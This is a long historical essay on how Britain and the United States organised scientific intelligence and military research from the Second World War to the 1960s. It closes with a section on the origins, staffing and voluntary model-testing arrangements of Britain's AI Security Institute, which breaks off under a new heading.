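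The chosen building was in Bryanston Square. Jones called it derelict and complained that it was far from all three service ministries and from SIS. The distance is his best objection, because the plan was supposed to keep the scientists close to the services. Instead they lost daily contact with them, and did not get a single overall chief in return.

The joint committee had thirteen members, and Jones said that only one besides himself had any experience of scientific intelligence. The chairmanship rotated every three months among at least eight people, so nobody held it long enough to learn the job or be held responsible for the results.

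Jones wanted a small staff that stayed inside SIS, whose chief, Stewart Menzies, oversaw both the agents and the codebreakers. He admitted that such a section might grow into an empire that neglected the operational staffs it was meant to serve. But he thought it could keep in touch with those staffs from a distance more easily than it could with the collectors.

The proposals reached the Chiefs of Staff on 14 August 1945. The National Archives' listing of their agenda also includes the Japanese surrender and the occupation of Hong Kong, which supports Jones's complaint that senior people had no time for the subject. On the same day the Chiefs considered a Joint Intelligence Bureau (JIB), a central body for subjects such as foreign economies, ports and terrain. Dylan (2010), in *The Joint Intelligence Bureau*, calls it a compromise between those who wanted to centralise military intelligence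 completely and those who wanted to keep the services independent. Scientific intelligence, which Jones had shown to be hard to divide, ended up less centralised than the subjects given to the JIB.

Menzies disliked Blackett's scheme too, and said he was "damned" if he would work with three different scientists. He asked Jones to stay on in the SIS half of his old job. Jones instead applied for a chair at Aberdeen University in February 1946 and sent a nine-page resignation letter on 31 May, according to Hayward and Powell's *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Reginald Victor Jones* (2000). He wrote that a committee goes only "as far as common agreement and compromise will allow", whereas the head of an intelligence organisation needs the freedom of a commander. He also complained that JIC members changed too often to learn the work, and that they put their own services first because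 their promotion depended on it.

Most retellings of this dispute rely on Jones, who had been in charge throughout the war and was about to become one of thirteen members of a committee. Cummings, who reproduces Jones's account at length, was chief adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson and has his own quarrel with the civil service. The later changes to the system are better evidence, because the officials who made them had no obligation to Jones.

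### From committees to a directorate

The joint committees had practical trouble from the start. Cabinet Office secretaries could not always get to Bryanston Square for meetings called at short notice, so the committees had to ask for their own clerks.

Francis Crick, a physicist who had designed naval mines during the war, worked in the new organisation and tried to get Jones's scheme adopted. "It's no use reorganising with just the same old gang", he wrote, and he asked for a livelier leader. He did not succeed and left for Cambridge, where he later helped discover the structure of DNA.

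The government replaced the rotating chairmanship with a permanent one. It appointed David Brunt, a professor of meteorology, who found the job so exasperating that he resigned within a year. The permanent chairman still had no authority over the sections, whose staff worked for the services.

By May 1948 the committees' chairman sat on the JIC alongside the heads of SIS, the Security Service and the three service intelligence branches, according to Case's *The Joint Intelligence Committee and the German Question, 1947-61*. Jones's wartime section had never had its own seat. He had reached ministers through his friendship with Lindemann, and that access could not pass to a successor.

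Tizard, who had returned to government as the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser, told Jones that the Joint Intelligence Committee wanted him back, but Jones refused. The committee took up the subject again in 1949 and drafted a report to the Chiefs of Staff on reorganising scientific and technical intelligence. In April 1950 the three service scientific sections merged into a single Directorate of Scientific Intelligence. This ended Blackett's division of the scientists after less than five years, two years before Jones returned.

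The new directorate put the scientists under one head and covered electronics, guided weapons and "scientific orders of battle", records of which foreign scientists and institutes worked on what. The technical sections, whose officers studied foreign equipment, stayed with the services. Their work was coordinated by a committee that kept foreign technical developments under review. Under the *Charter for the Joint Technical Intelligence Committee*, the Director of Scientific Intelligence was its chairman, and its members were the heads of the technical sections and a representative of the Joint Intelligence Bureau.

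### Jones's second term and the end of the separate directorate

Churchill became prime minister again in 1951 and asked Jones to come back. Jones served as Director of Scientific Intelligence from 1952 to the end of 1953. He had accepted on a promise that atomic intelligence would come under his control, but it never did.

Jones found the Ministry of Defence chaotic. He said that papers sometimes went out with the signatures of the Chiefs of Staff when none of them had seen the text, and that each service kept its best officers for its own ministry. He also opposed the arrangements for electronic intelligence, again without success. By the time he took his complaints to Churchill, the prime minister had suffered a stroke and was too exhausted to act. Hayward and Powell call the episode "a largely unsatisfactory experience".

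Jones now had a directorate and a prime minister who admired him, yet he achieved much less than he had as a junior official in 1940. He attributed this to trying to follow the ministry's rules and not asking Churchill to intervene. During the war he had often gone around the official channels. Atomic intelligence and the technical sections also remained outside his control, so he was a single head in name only. He may also have been better at solving urgent problems than at negotiating with departments, which takes up much of a peacetime director's time.

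Peacetime also made it harder to recruit the small, brilliant staff Jones wanted. The war had brought in people who would otherwise have stayed at their universities. Jones thought that good scientists would usually find intelligence less interesting than research, since it is "a parasitic activity" that tries to discover what someone else has already done. This was a serious problem for the organisation he preferred, because a small section depends heavily on the ability of each member.

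In 1954 the JIB absorbed the directorate. Jones regarded this as a downgrading, because scientific intelligence again "had no independent voice at the top level". The bureau's head, Kenneth Strong, who had been Eisenhower's wartime intelligence chief, now stood between the scientists and the JIC. But the JIB was gaining responsibilities and status, as Reviews in History's *Defence Intelligence and the Cold War* describes. The scientists also worked more closely with economic analysts. Estimating a bomber force, for example, requires scientists to judge how far an aircraft can fly and economists to judge how many a factory can build.

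| Date | Scientific intelligence | Technical intelligence | Atomic intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Three service sections and a joint committee | Three service sections and a joint committee | Separate organisation |
| 1950 | One directorate | Unchanged, with the scientific director as chairman | Separate organisation |
| 1954 | Division of the JIB | Service sections | Separate organisation |
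| 1957 | Division of the JIB | Service sections | Division of the JIB |
| 1964 | Defence Intelligence Staff | Defence Intelligence Staff | Defence Intelligence Staff |

In 1957 the JIB, which had already taken over Jones's directorate, also took over atomic intelligence. This united scientific and atomic intelligence, as Churchill had promised Jones. In 1964 the government combined the three service ministries in a new Ministry of Defence, and the Defence Intelligence Staff replaced the JIB. The scientific directorate became the Directorate of Scientific and Technical Intelligence.

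By then Britain had a central organisation, as Jones had wanted, though it was far larger than he had in mind. He had been right that the service sections needed a common head, but the reforms do not show that the head had to be an exceptional scientist with a tiny staff.

### Judging the German atomic programme

Atomic intelligence began during the war, when Britain wanted to know whether Germany was building a bomb. Eric Welsh, a naval officer in SIS, handled much of the collection. Michael Perrin, a senior official in Tube Alloys, the British atomic programme, was the link to scientists who could interpret the reports.

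The most alarming reports came from Norway, where the Germans were increasing production of heavy water at the Vemork plant. Heavy water slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, so it is useful in a reactor that runs on natural uranium. A country that wants heavy water may be working towards a bomb, or its physicists may only be doing experiments. In February 1943, before the British knew which was true, Norwegian saboteurs sent from Britain wrecked the equipment.

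Even a conversation with a leading German physicist could mislead. Werner Heisenberg visited Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941. After the war, in a letter that Cummings quotes, Heisenberg said he had probably told Bohr that a bomb would take an enormous technical effort, and that one could only hope it would not succeed during the war. But in a letter he never sent, which his family released in 2002, Bohr recalled the firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons. In 1942 the Germans decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war.

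Proving that Germany was not building a bomb was especially hard because early atomic research looks much like ordinary university physics. The British therefore considered what a German bomb programme could not do without. Rudolf Peierls, whose calculation with Otto Frisch had led to the MAUD Committee, studied German journals and the lists of university lecture courses. He found most of the physicists in their usual places, teaching their usual subjects, whereas a large programme would have taken many of them away. Such a programme would also have needed a huge plant to separate uranium-235, and the British knew roughly what that involved because their own side was designing one.

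By early 1944 the British had concluded that Germany was doing only small-scale nuclear research. General Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, wanted more proof and sent a mission to Europe behind the advancing armies. In November 1944 the mission found papers in Strasbourg that supported the British view. Groves's caution was reasonable, because a mistake could have been catastrophic and the Germans might have found a cheaper method that the Allies had missed. In August 1945 hidden microphones at Farm Hall, an English country house, recorded captured German physicists refusing at first to believe the news of Hiroshima.

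### Why atomic intelligence stayed separate

Jones said that Blackett had "overlooked" atomic intelligence, which stayed with Welsh and Perrin and remained inside SIS, where other scientific intelligence had lost its place. But on 11 September 1945, within weeks of Blackett's proposals, the Joint Intelligence Sub-Committee (1945), as the JIC was then called, discussed plans for a combined Anglo-American organisation for atomic intelligence. Under one option, the organisation's reports in Britain would go only to Sir John Anderson, the minister who had been responsible for Tube Alloys, and he would decide who else could read them. Under another, they would go to Anderson, the Americans and the joint scientific committee at the same time.

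British officials deliberately restricted the reports, mainly to keep American trust. They thought the Americans feared that if more people saw the reports, scientists with commercial interests might pass on what they learned. Menzies wanted at least a narrow connection with the joint scientific committee, so he proposed that Welsh and a scientist from Tube Alloys act as the link.

Britain shared other scientific intelligence with the Americans much more easily than atomic information, because the McMahon Act of 1946 severely restricted the atomic information that American officials could share with any foreign country. In 1947 the Joint Intelligence Sub-Committee generally agreed that suitable reports from the joint scientific and technical committees should go to the Americans through the British mission in Washington.

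The restricted channel still had some value. After an American aircraft in September 1949 detected signs of the first Soviet atomic test, a flight from Britain helped confirm that the radioactive material had not come from an American explosion, according to *Living in the shadow* (O'Daly, 2016). The Americans might have been slower to involve a British organisation that circulated its reports widely.

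Separation was a poor defence, however, against spies who had access to the restricted information. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked for Tube Alloys and then at Los Alamos, had already given the Soviet Union details of the bomb. Kim Philby, the SIS liaison officer with the CIA and a Soviet agent, probably told Moscow that the Allies had detected the test.

The division also made assessments harder. A bomber is a much greater threat if there are atomic bombs for it to carry, and the weight of a warhead helps to explain the size of a missile. Analysts working on aircraft and missiles therefore needed atomic intelligence. Germans returning from the Soviet Union might know about both subjects, so two British organisations had reason to question the same people.

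### How well Britain judged Soviet weapons

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, several years earlier than Western intelligence had expected. British analysts had few sources inside the country, and they judged Soviet progress partly by how long the same work had taken the British and Americans. Knowledge of the Allied programme had helped them rule out a German bomb, but it made them too confident about how long a Soviet one would take.

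This failure is weak evidence against Blackett's committees, because atomic intelligence lay outside them. A small specialist organisation handled it, and its place inside SIS and close ties to the Americans resembled what Jones wanted for all scientific intelligence. The Americans organised the work differently and were surprised too. Both countries most likely failed because Soviet secrecy defeated their methods and espionage had helped Soviet scientists work faster.

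Aldrich, in *British intelligence and the special relationship*, argues that news of the Soviet atomic test caused a major rethink of British strategy in 1950. But British war planning had centred on 1957 because that was when Britain itself would be ready for war, so the mistaken forecast of the Soviet bomb probably did less harm to the planning than it might have.

Britain did much better at finding out where the Soviet Union carried out its military research. Maddrell (1998), in *Britain's exploitation of Occupied Germany for scientific and technical intelligence*, shows how the British questioned large numbers of prisoners of war who had returned from the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. Between 1949 and 1958 the Soviet authorities also sent home some 3,000 German scientists, engineers and technicians whom they had deported. British intelligence persuaded promising sources among them to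 come west. These sources described projects they had already left, so their knowledge was often out of date, but the locations they gave for laboratories and rocket centres were still useful. Spy planes later photographed many of these places. Maddrell concludes that the Germans helped to establish that Soviet military research and weapons were inferior to those of the West.

British estimates of the Soviet long-range bomber force were also fairly accurate. O'Daly compared British and American assessments using declassified files and found that British analysts did not inflate the numbers. Dylan credits the JIB with important work on Soviet bomber and missile production.

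Missiles were harder to judge. At first the British depended on returning Germans and on Grigori Tokaev, a Soviet colonel who was the first Soviet defector with access to information about ballistic missiles. In the late 1950s much of the evidence came from American radars in Turkey and the Aleutian Islands, which could follow Soviet test flights. Britain also ran a secret radar on Cyprus. O'Daly's overall verdict is favourable, and he finds that British intelligence on Soviet bombers and missiles was far better by 1962 than in 1949. Much of that improvement came from new ways of collecting information, including spy planes and satellites, rather than from the reorganisations in London.

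Intelligence on missiles also contributed to one of the most expensive British defence decisions of the period. In 1960 Harold Macmillan's government cancelled Blue Streak, a ballistic missile that ministers feared a Soviet attack could destroy on the ground. O'Daly calls this a rare case in which an intelligence assessment can be linked directly to a defence decision, and the assessment later proved inaccurate. By 1960 the JIB had handled both scientific and atomic intelligence for three years.

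## The United States: wartime research contracts and scientific intelligence in the CIA

The United States organised military research well before it organised scientific intelligence. From June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush ran a civilian research agency that answered to President Roosevelt, and he closed it in 1947. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), founded the same year, opened its Office of Scientific Intelligence (OSI) in January 1949, eight months before the first Soviet atomic test.

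### A research agency with its own money

In June 1940, as France was collapsing, Bush took Roosevelt a one-page proposal for a National Defense Research Committee (NDRC). Bush headed the Carnegie Institution, a private research organisation, and the presidents of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) supported him. Roosevelt created the committee on 27 June. Its money came from the president's discretionary funds (Gross and Sampat, 2020, *Organizing Crisis Innovation*). Unlike Tizard's committee, it could therefore pay for research without first persuading the army or the navy.

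The NDRC could find out whether a device worked but had little means of developing it for production. In June 1941 Roosevelt put it inside a larger Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), also under Bush, which could pay for development and medical research. Congress now provided the money. Annual spending rose from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $142.5 million two years later. Gross and Sampat put the total at more than $536 million, nearly $8 billion in 2020 prices, across more than 2,500 contracts. The encyclopedia entry *Office of Scientific Research and Development* gives a lower figure of almost $450 million.

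The OSRD had only about 1,500 people at its peak because universities and companies did the research. An idea could come from the armed services, an ally or Bush's own scientists. A specialist section worked out what the project would cost, how long it would take and who should do it. The committee voted on proposals every week and Bush made the final decision, though he could approve urgent requests immediately.

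The contracts were short, often for six months, and described the problem only in general terms. A contractor had to give the government a report on its findings, not a working device. This suited research, since nobody could promise that an idea would work. Most contractors started work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract.

Working quickly had drawbacks. The government paid contractors' costs plus overheads, and a post-war review of the largest contractors found that about half had received too much. Several companies refused to sign the first version of the contract, which let the committee decide who would own their inventions. Bush's staff then let most companies keep their patents and gave the government free use of the inventions for defence. Ten states received about 90 per cent of the money, because the committee chose the institutions most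 likely to produce results quickly.

### Radar jamming from request to use

Shortly after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the NDRC was asked to develop ways to jam enemy radar. Frederick Terman, an engineer from Stanford, started a group at MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which the NDRC had set up in 1940 to build radar around the British cavity magnetron. Jamming needed different staff and security rules, so in March 1942 the OSRD gave the work its own division and a contract with Harvard. Terman moved there in July with more than 100 people. The Harvard laboratory grew to 800 people, including retrained biologists and chemists.

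One of its products, a transmitter called Carpet, jammed the Würzburg radars that aimed German anti-aircraft guns. American bombers first used it over Germany in October 1943, 22 months after Pearl Harbor. By 1945 the armed services had bought about $300 million worth of jamming equipment.

The OSRD also sent scientists to bases and battlefields. Military testers had sometimes misused new devices and concluded that they were no good. Officers attached to each division told the scientists what the forces needed and helped arrange trials and production. Bush later said most worthwhile programmes began with specialists and officers who knew the problem first-hand.

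In 1947 Bush closed the OSRD over the objections of some of his staff. He hoped its absence would make the need for a permanent civilian science agency more obvious. Its contracts passed to the Office of Naval Research, the National Institutes of Health and the Atomic Energy Commission. The National Science Foundation was not created until 1950. The government continued to pay universities for research, but no civilian agency now connected that research with the needs of all three armed services.

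### The Office of Scientific Intelligence

Bush also helped start American scientific intelligence. A military research board he chaired pressed the CIA's predecessor to set up a scientific branch in late 1946. The branch did little more than advise regional analysts. In 1948 two official reviews found the whole effort inadequate, and the CIA responded by merging the branch with its nuclear energy group to form OSI.

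OSI's first head, Willard Machle, and his staff adopted what Montague (1971), in *General Walter Bedell Smith as Director of Central Intelligence*, calls the British conception of scientific intelligence. They wanted to follow foreign research and development up to the start of series production. The army, navy and air force thought the CIA should study basic science and leave weapons to them. Machle's definition was better suited to giving early warning, because work in a foreign laboratory continues past the point where research becomes a weapon. But the services had most of the people who knew how weapons worked.

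Machle also disliked depending on spies who knew no science. When he suspected the CIA's clandestine service of holding back reports, he encouraged members of his staff who had contacts there to get the reports secretly. The agency found out and asked him to resign. The chemist Marshall Chadwell, a milder man, replaced him in March 1950.

### Estimates of the first Soviet atomic bomb

Until 1949 the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates was responsible for estimating when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Its nuclear analysts were physicists and engineers, many from the intelligence section of the Manhattan Project. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces their estimates from one report to the next.

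| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | 1950 to 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | Not given |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951 | Not given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| *First test* | *29 August 1949* | |

The first estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb was a single paragraph in a longer report, which described such forecasts as "at best educated guesswork". Later estimates were more precise but less accurate. By July 1948 the CIA was telling the president that mid-1950 was the earliest date even "remotely possible" for a Soviet bomb (Atomic Archive, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*).

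The analysts relied heavily on evidence about the supply of uranium. The United States and Britain controlled most of the rich ore outside the Soviet Union, and pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of its own. In December 1946, a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making exceptionally pure calcium, which can be used to produce uranium metal. The factory was soon shipping 30 tons of calcium a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year.

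That much calcium could produce about 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The CIA estimated Soviet uranium reserves at about 2,200 tons, which would last only three years at that rate. Either the calcium was a poor guide to uranium production or the reserves were larger than the surveys suggested. In June 1947 the analysts trusted the surveys and concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly. They were wrong, because the Soviet Union was already mining uranium in the Urals. A year later the CIA raised its estimate of the reserves but still thought 1953 the most probable date.

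The American programme was a fairly good timetable for the Soviet one, although Steury also blames the analysts for using it. The United States took 31 months to get from its first reactor, in December 1942, to its first bomb test. In June 1947 the analysts assumed that the Soviet Union might have just reached the first-reactor stage, and they added 31 months to get January 1950. The first Soviet reactor had started up in December 1946, and the bomb test followed 32 months later, so the analysts' date was about five months too late. Their larger mistake was to treat that date as a worst case and move the probable date to 1953.

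By mid-1949 there were signs that the Soviet Union had completed a plant for extracting plutonium. A document published by the National Security Archive shows that analysts noticed these signs but thought the Soviets might have built the plant before they had any plutonium to extract, as the Americans had done. If the Soviets really were short of uranium, every new piece of evidence had an innocent explanation.

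Steury and the Archive's William Burr also blame inattention. None of the roughly 80 estimates that the estimates office produced between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb, because the office was preoccupied with crises in Europe and with whether the Soviet Union intended to attack. The office judged, largely correctly, that the Soviet Union did not intend to.

### What changed after the test

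President Truman announced on 23 September that the United States had detected the test. The Soviet government had not known that the United States could detect a distant atomic explosion, according to History News Network. Yet only three days before the announcement, analysts had issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, according to the National Security Archive. The detection system had worked, but the analysts had either not received its findings or ignored them.

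On 29 September, Machle complained to the CIA's director of an "almost total failure" by conventional intelligence, meaning its reliance on old geological surveys. But the report of 24 August carried OSI's serial number, so his own office had repeated the wrong date five days before the test.

In October the CIA's director created the Scientific Intelligence Committee, with Machle as chair, to coordinate the work of the CIA, the State Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and the three armed services. The Office of Reports and Estimates failed to foresee the Korean War, and the CIA's new director, Walter Bedell Smith, broke it up in late 1950. A small Office of National Estimates took over the most important judgements and drew on other agencies' research.

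These reforms dealt with poor coordination, but there is little sign that they quickly improved forecasts of Soviet science. In its semi-annual estimate of July 1950, the CIA still held that the Soviet bomb programme had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project, although a British court had convicted Klaus Fuchs that March. The timing of the first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August 1953, was another shock, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

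### The armed services take weapons back

The services had reluctantly accepted the Scientific Intelligence Committee, mainly because the Defense Department's own research board was unhappy with what military intelligence gave it. They tolerated a subcommittee on atomic energy, where the CIA had special expertise. They objected much more to those Machle and Chadwell set up on missiles, electronics, aircraft and other weapons.

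In February 1951 the army's representative questioned whether the committee needed any subcommittees on weapons. The three services voted against the three civilian agencies, so the committee could not settle the matter. A year later the services set up their own subcommittees on four of the same subjects, then argued that the CIA's subcommittees should close because they duplicated the work. The military members, whom Montague describes as "in effect on strike", also refused to attend a conference on missiles and electronics that the committee had arranged with the British.

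Smith gave way, and on 14 August 1952 he signed the CIA directive *Production of Scientific and Technical Intelligence*. It gave the services primary responsibility for intelligence on weapons and military equipment, including the research behind them. This covered guided missiles, radar, and chemical and biological warfare. The CIA got basic science, civilian medicine and Soviet scientific resources, including the history and philosophy of science. All the agencies could work on atomic energy.

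The settlement came two years after Britain merged its armed services' scientific sections into one directorate, so the two countries had moved in opposite directions. The settlement's main danger was that each service would judge the foreign weapons it was asking Congress for money to counter. But under the directive, no agency was the final authority on any subject, and each could carry out studies to supplement the others' work. OSI used this freedom to build its own knowledge of weapons. This left the United States with rival groups of analysts, which was wasteful but gave policymakers a way to find out when the evidence was weak.

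### Spy planes, satellites and the missile gap

The analysts' main difficulty was still a lack of facts. In 1953 an American attaché saw a new Soviet long-range bomber near Moscow, and President Eisenhower began to worry about a surprise attack. The following year he asked James Killian, the president of MIT, to study the problem. Killian recruited 42 scientists and engineers, and put Edwin Land, the inventor of the instant camera, in charge of the panel on intelligence. Land thought a committee should be small enough to fit in a taxi, so his panel had six members.

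Welzenbach's *Science and Technology* describes how Land's panel interviewed the generals and admirals in charge of intelligence and was alarmed that they could not answer its questions. Spies inside the Soviet Union were producing little. Land and Killian proposed to Eisenhower an aircraft, the U-2, that could fly high enough to photograph Soviet bomber bases. Eisenhower agreed, but gave the project to the CIA to keep it away from the Defense Department's bureaucracy and the rivalry between the services. The U-2 first flew over the Soviet Union in July 1956, less than two years after he approved it.

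By then the worry was shifting from bombers to missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, and John Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. U-2 flights could cover only part of the Soviet Union, so analysts who found no missiles in the photographs could not tell whether there were none or the aircraft had missed them. The flights stopped after the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960.

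The first successful American photographic satellite, Corona, flew that August. A single mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. The first Soviet intercontinental missile was so large that it needed a railway and a big fixed launching site, which were hard to hide from repeated photography. In June 1961 the American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had between 50 and 100 launchers for such missiles. In September they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, but even that was too high, and the missile gap was in fact in the United States' favour.

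The satellites could show that something was absent, which better analysis alone could not have done. They were less useful for determining what a weapon could do. According to the CIA's history of OSI, the agencies agreed about Soviet missiles in their 1959 estimate but disagreed about numbers and capabilities by 1964, partly because they had more data to interpret. OSI became expert at reading telemetry, the radio signals a missile sends back to its designers during a test. Its analysts could use these signals to work out the missile's range and the weight it could carry.

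### The Directorate of Science and Technology

The people who built the U-2 and Corona belonged to the CIA's clandestine service from 1959. Killian and Land thought this was a mistake, especially after the service used the U-2 in the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Both men sat on the president's intelligence advisory board, and they urged the new CIA director, John McCone, to put all the agency's scientific work in a separate directorate.

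McCone first tried to bring the CIA's scientific work together in February 1962, when he created a Directorate of Research. It controlled too little of that work, because the head of analysis refused to give up the Office of Scientific Intelligence and the clandestine service kept its technical staff. The directorate's head, Herbert Scoville, resigned in frustration the following year. In March 1963 the advisory board sent McCone a detailed plan for a stronger organisation.

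McCone offered Scoville's job to Albert Wheelon, a missile expert in his thirties who was running OSI. In *And the Truth Shall Keep You Free*, Wheelon recalled telling McCone that there was no point in screwing another good bulb into a faulty socket. He refused the job until McCone agreed to move OSI into the directorate, and he also won higher pay for scientists and engineers. The Directorate of Science and Technology opened on 5 August 1963.

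Wheelon also had to stop the Defense Department from taking over the CIA's satellites, because Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, wanted all reconnaissance under the air force. Wheelon admitted that two organisations would cost more than one, but argued that competition was worth the expense because the air force's own satellite programme had produced only 2,000 feet of film in several years. Although Wheelon was judging a rival, Corona, which the CIA ran jointly with the air force, had been far more successful than that programme.

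Putting designers and analysts together had practical benefits. Wheelon asked outside scientists to work with photographic interpreters to decide how much detail satellite photographs needed to show. They concluded that no improvement to the existing camera would be enough, and the CIA began work on a new system. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, satellite photographs had been useless because the film returned to Earth in a capsule and took weeks to reach analysts. Wheelon asked a young CIA physicist, Leslie Dirks, to find a way to send pictures by radio, and the first satellite to do so flew in 1976.

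### Why the Defense Department created ARPA

Sputnik also changed how the United States chose military research. In 1957 the army, navy and air force were running competing missile and space projects, and each wanted control of military space. The defence secretary, Neil McElroy, created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in February 1958 over the services' objections. Welzenbach gives ARPA's creation as an example of the influence of the president's science advisers, then led by Killian.

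ARPA belonged to the Defense Department but not to any of the armed services. It had its own budget and answered to the defence secretary, so it could start a project that no service had asked for or that several wanted to control. It had no laboratories of its own. A small staff chose projects and paid companies, universities and the services' laboratories to carry them out, much as the OSRD had done.

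The OSRD, however, had worked mainly on problems that officers brought to it. That made sense in a war, when the forces knew what was killing their men. In peacetime, a service may have little interest in a technology that threatens its favourite weapons or has no obvious use yet. ARPA's independence allowed it to pursue such technologies, but no service was obliged to use the results. A new weapon still depended on a service to adopt it, buy it in quantity and train people to operate it.

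ARPA nearly lost its purpose within two years. NASA, the new civilian space agency, took over much of its space programme, and the armed services took back most of the rest. ARPA survived by moving to missile defence, the detection of nuclear tests and, from 1962, computing. In 1972 it became the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, or DARPA.

### Whether America kept what Britain gave up

Cummings argues that the British government forgot what it had learned in the war. By naming an intelligence award after R. V. Jones, the CIA has encouraged the view that the Americans remembered. Wheelon received the award in 1994.

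The comparison is fair for research money and scientists' access to the president. Federal contracts with universities continued after 1945 on a scale Britain could not match. Killian, who had helped administer the wartime Radiation Laboratory, became Eisenhower's science adviser in 1957 and met him almost daily. Killian's access, like Jones's access to Churchill, began with personal trust, but Eisenhower made the adviser's role a permanent post.

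It is much less fair for the organisations themselves. The United States closed the OSRD two years after the war and had no central office for scientific intelligence until 1949. It then gave most work on foreign weapons to the separate services. This was close to the arrangement that had led Jones to resign and that Britain had already abandoned for its scientists.

Most of the favourable accounts come from inside the CIA. A former OSI manager wrote much of the agency's history of the office, and Welzenbach calls the science directorate a monument to the wisdom of Land and Killian. A declassified study published by The Black Vault describes the directorate as perhaps McCone's most lasting achievement. The outside historian Jeffrey Richelson, writing for the National Security Archive, agrees that the directorate was important and thinks earlier histories neglected it. Outside work on the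 1949 failure is much less flattering, but so is the work of Steury and Montague, who both wrote for the CIA.

Between 1963 and 1976 the CIA's science directorate came close to being the single body Jones had wanted. It designed satellites, handled their data and housed OSI's analysts, though it was far larger than he had planned and the services still had their own analysts. In November 1976 the CIA moved OSI back to the analysis directorate so that all its finished reports would come from one place, and in 1980 it merged OSI into a new office.

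## Britain's AI Security Institute and the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI, and researches the risks they pose. Rishi Sunak's government created it in 2023, and Andy Burnham's government decided in July 2026 to move it into the Prime Minister's office. Like Jones's wartime section, it has to find out what an unfamiliar technology can do and tell ministers in time for them to act. But the institute mostly studies products that American companies have agreed to let it examine, and no British law requires them to do so.

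### From vaccines to AI models

In the spring of 2020, nobody knew which vaccine against COVID-19 would work, or whether any would. The government set up a Vaccine Taskforce under Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who invested in new drugs. She reported to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, and her staff included people from industry who knew how companies develop and make vaccines. The Taskforce ordered several types of vaccine before trials had shown which were effective, accepting that it might waste some money. Britain began vaccinating people that December, before any other Western country.

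Much of this success came from having one urgent goal and permission to take financial risks. An ordinary purchasing department would have wanted proof that a vaccine worked before paying for it, and by then other countries might have bought the first doses.

In 2023 Sunak's government used the same design for AI, with an outside chair, a short chain of command and a separate budget. It appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government promised the same agility and "delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

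The AI Taskforce had less bargaining power than Bingham's Vaccine Taskforce. Drug companies wanted Britain's orders, but Hogarth needed AI companies to show him their models and had no comparable order to offer. The Vaccine Taskforce could also close once Britain had its vaccines, whereas a body that tests AI models has to be permanent because companies keep releasing new ones.

The Government Office for Science, which supports the chief scientific adviser, also advised ministers that year, writing five scenarios for AI in 2030. In some of them, very capable systems raised serious doubts about safety, and in one, AI disappointed people. The scenarios helped officials check whether a policy would work in several different futures. They were not forecasts, and officials needed evidence about real models to judge which future was becoming more likely.

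The government renamed Hogarth's group the Frontier AI Taskforce. It turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of Sunak's AI summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told MPs that the new name better described the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

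| Date | Body | Led by | Place in government |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce, later the Frontier AI Taskforce | Ian Hogarth, chair | Reported to the prime minister and technology secretary |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | Oliver Ilott, founding director | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| February 2025 | AI Security Institute | Ilott, then Adam Beaumont as interim director | Unchanged |
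| July 2026 | AI Security Institute | Henry de Zoete, director by September | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet |

### Staff, money and legal powers

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that the institute has more than a hundred technical experts. That is a large group compared with Jones's section. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with attracting very good people to government even though private companies pay more. The institute partly avoids Jones's problem of recruiting scientists in peacetime because its staff do research and publish some of it.

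The institute's budget is less clear. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) cites £500 million from the latest Budget, on top of £200 million from the previous Spending Review, but the £500 million also has to pay for cyber defences that use AI and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, report an incident or delay a release. It tests models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with their developers, as Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By then it had tested more than 30 models. The institute can test open-weight models, which anyone can download, without permission. But it depends on companies for access to the leading closed models, especially to find dangers before release.

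### From access to a report

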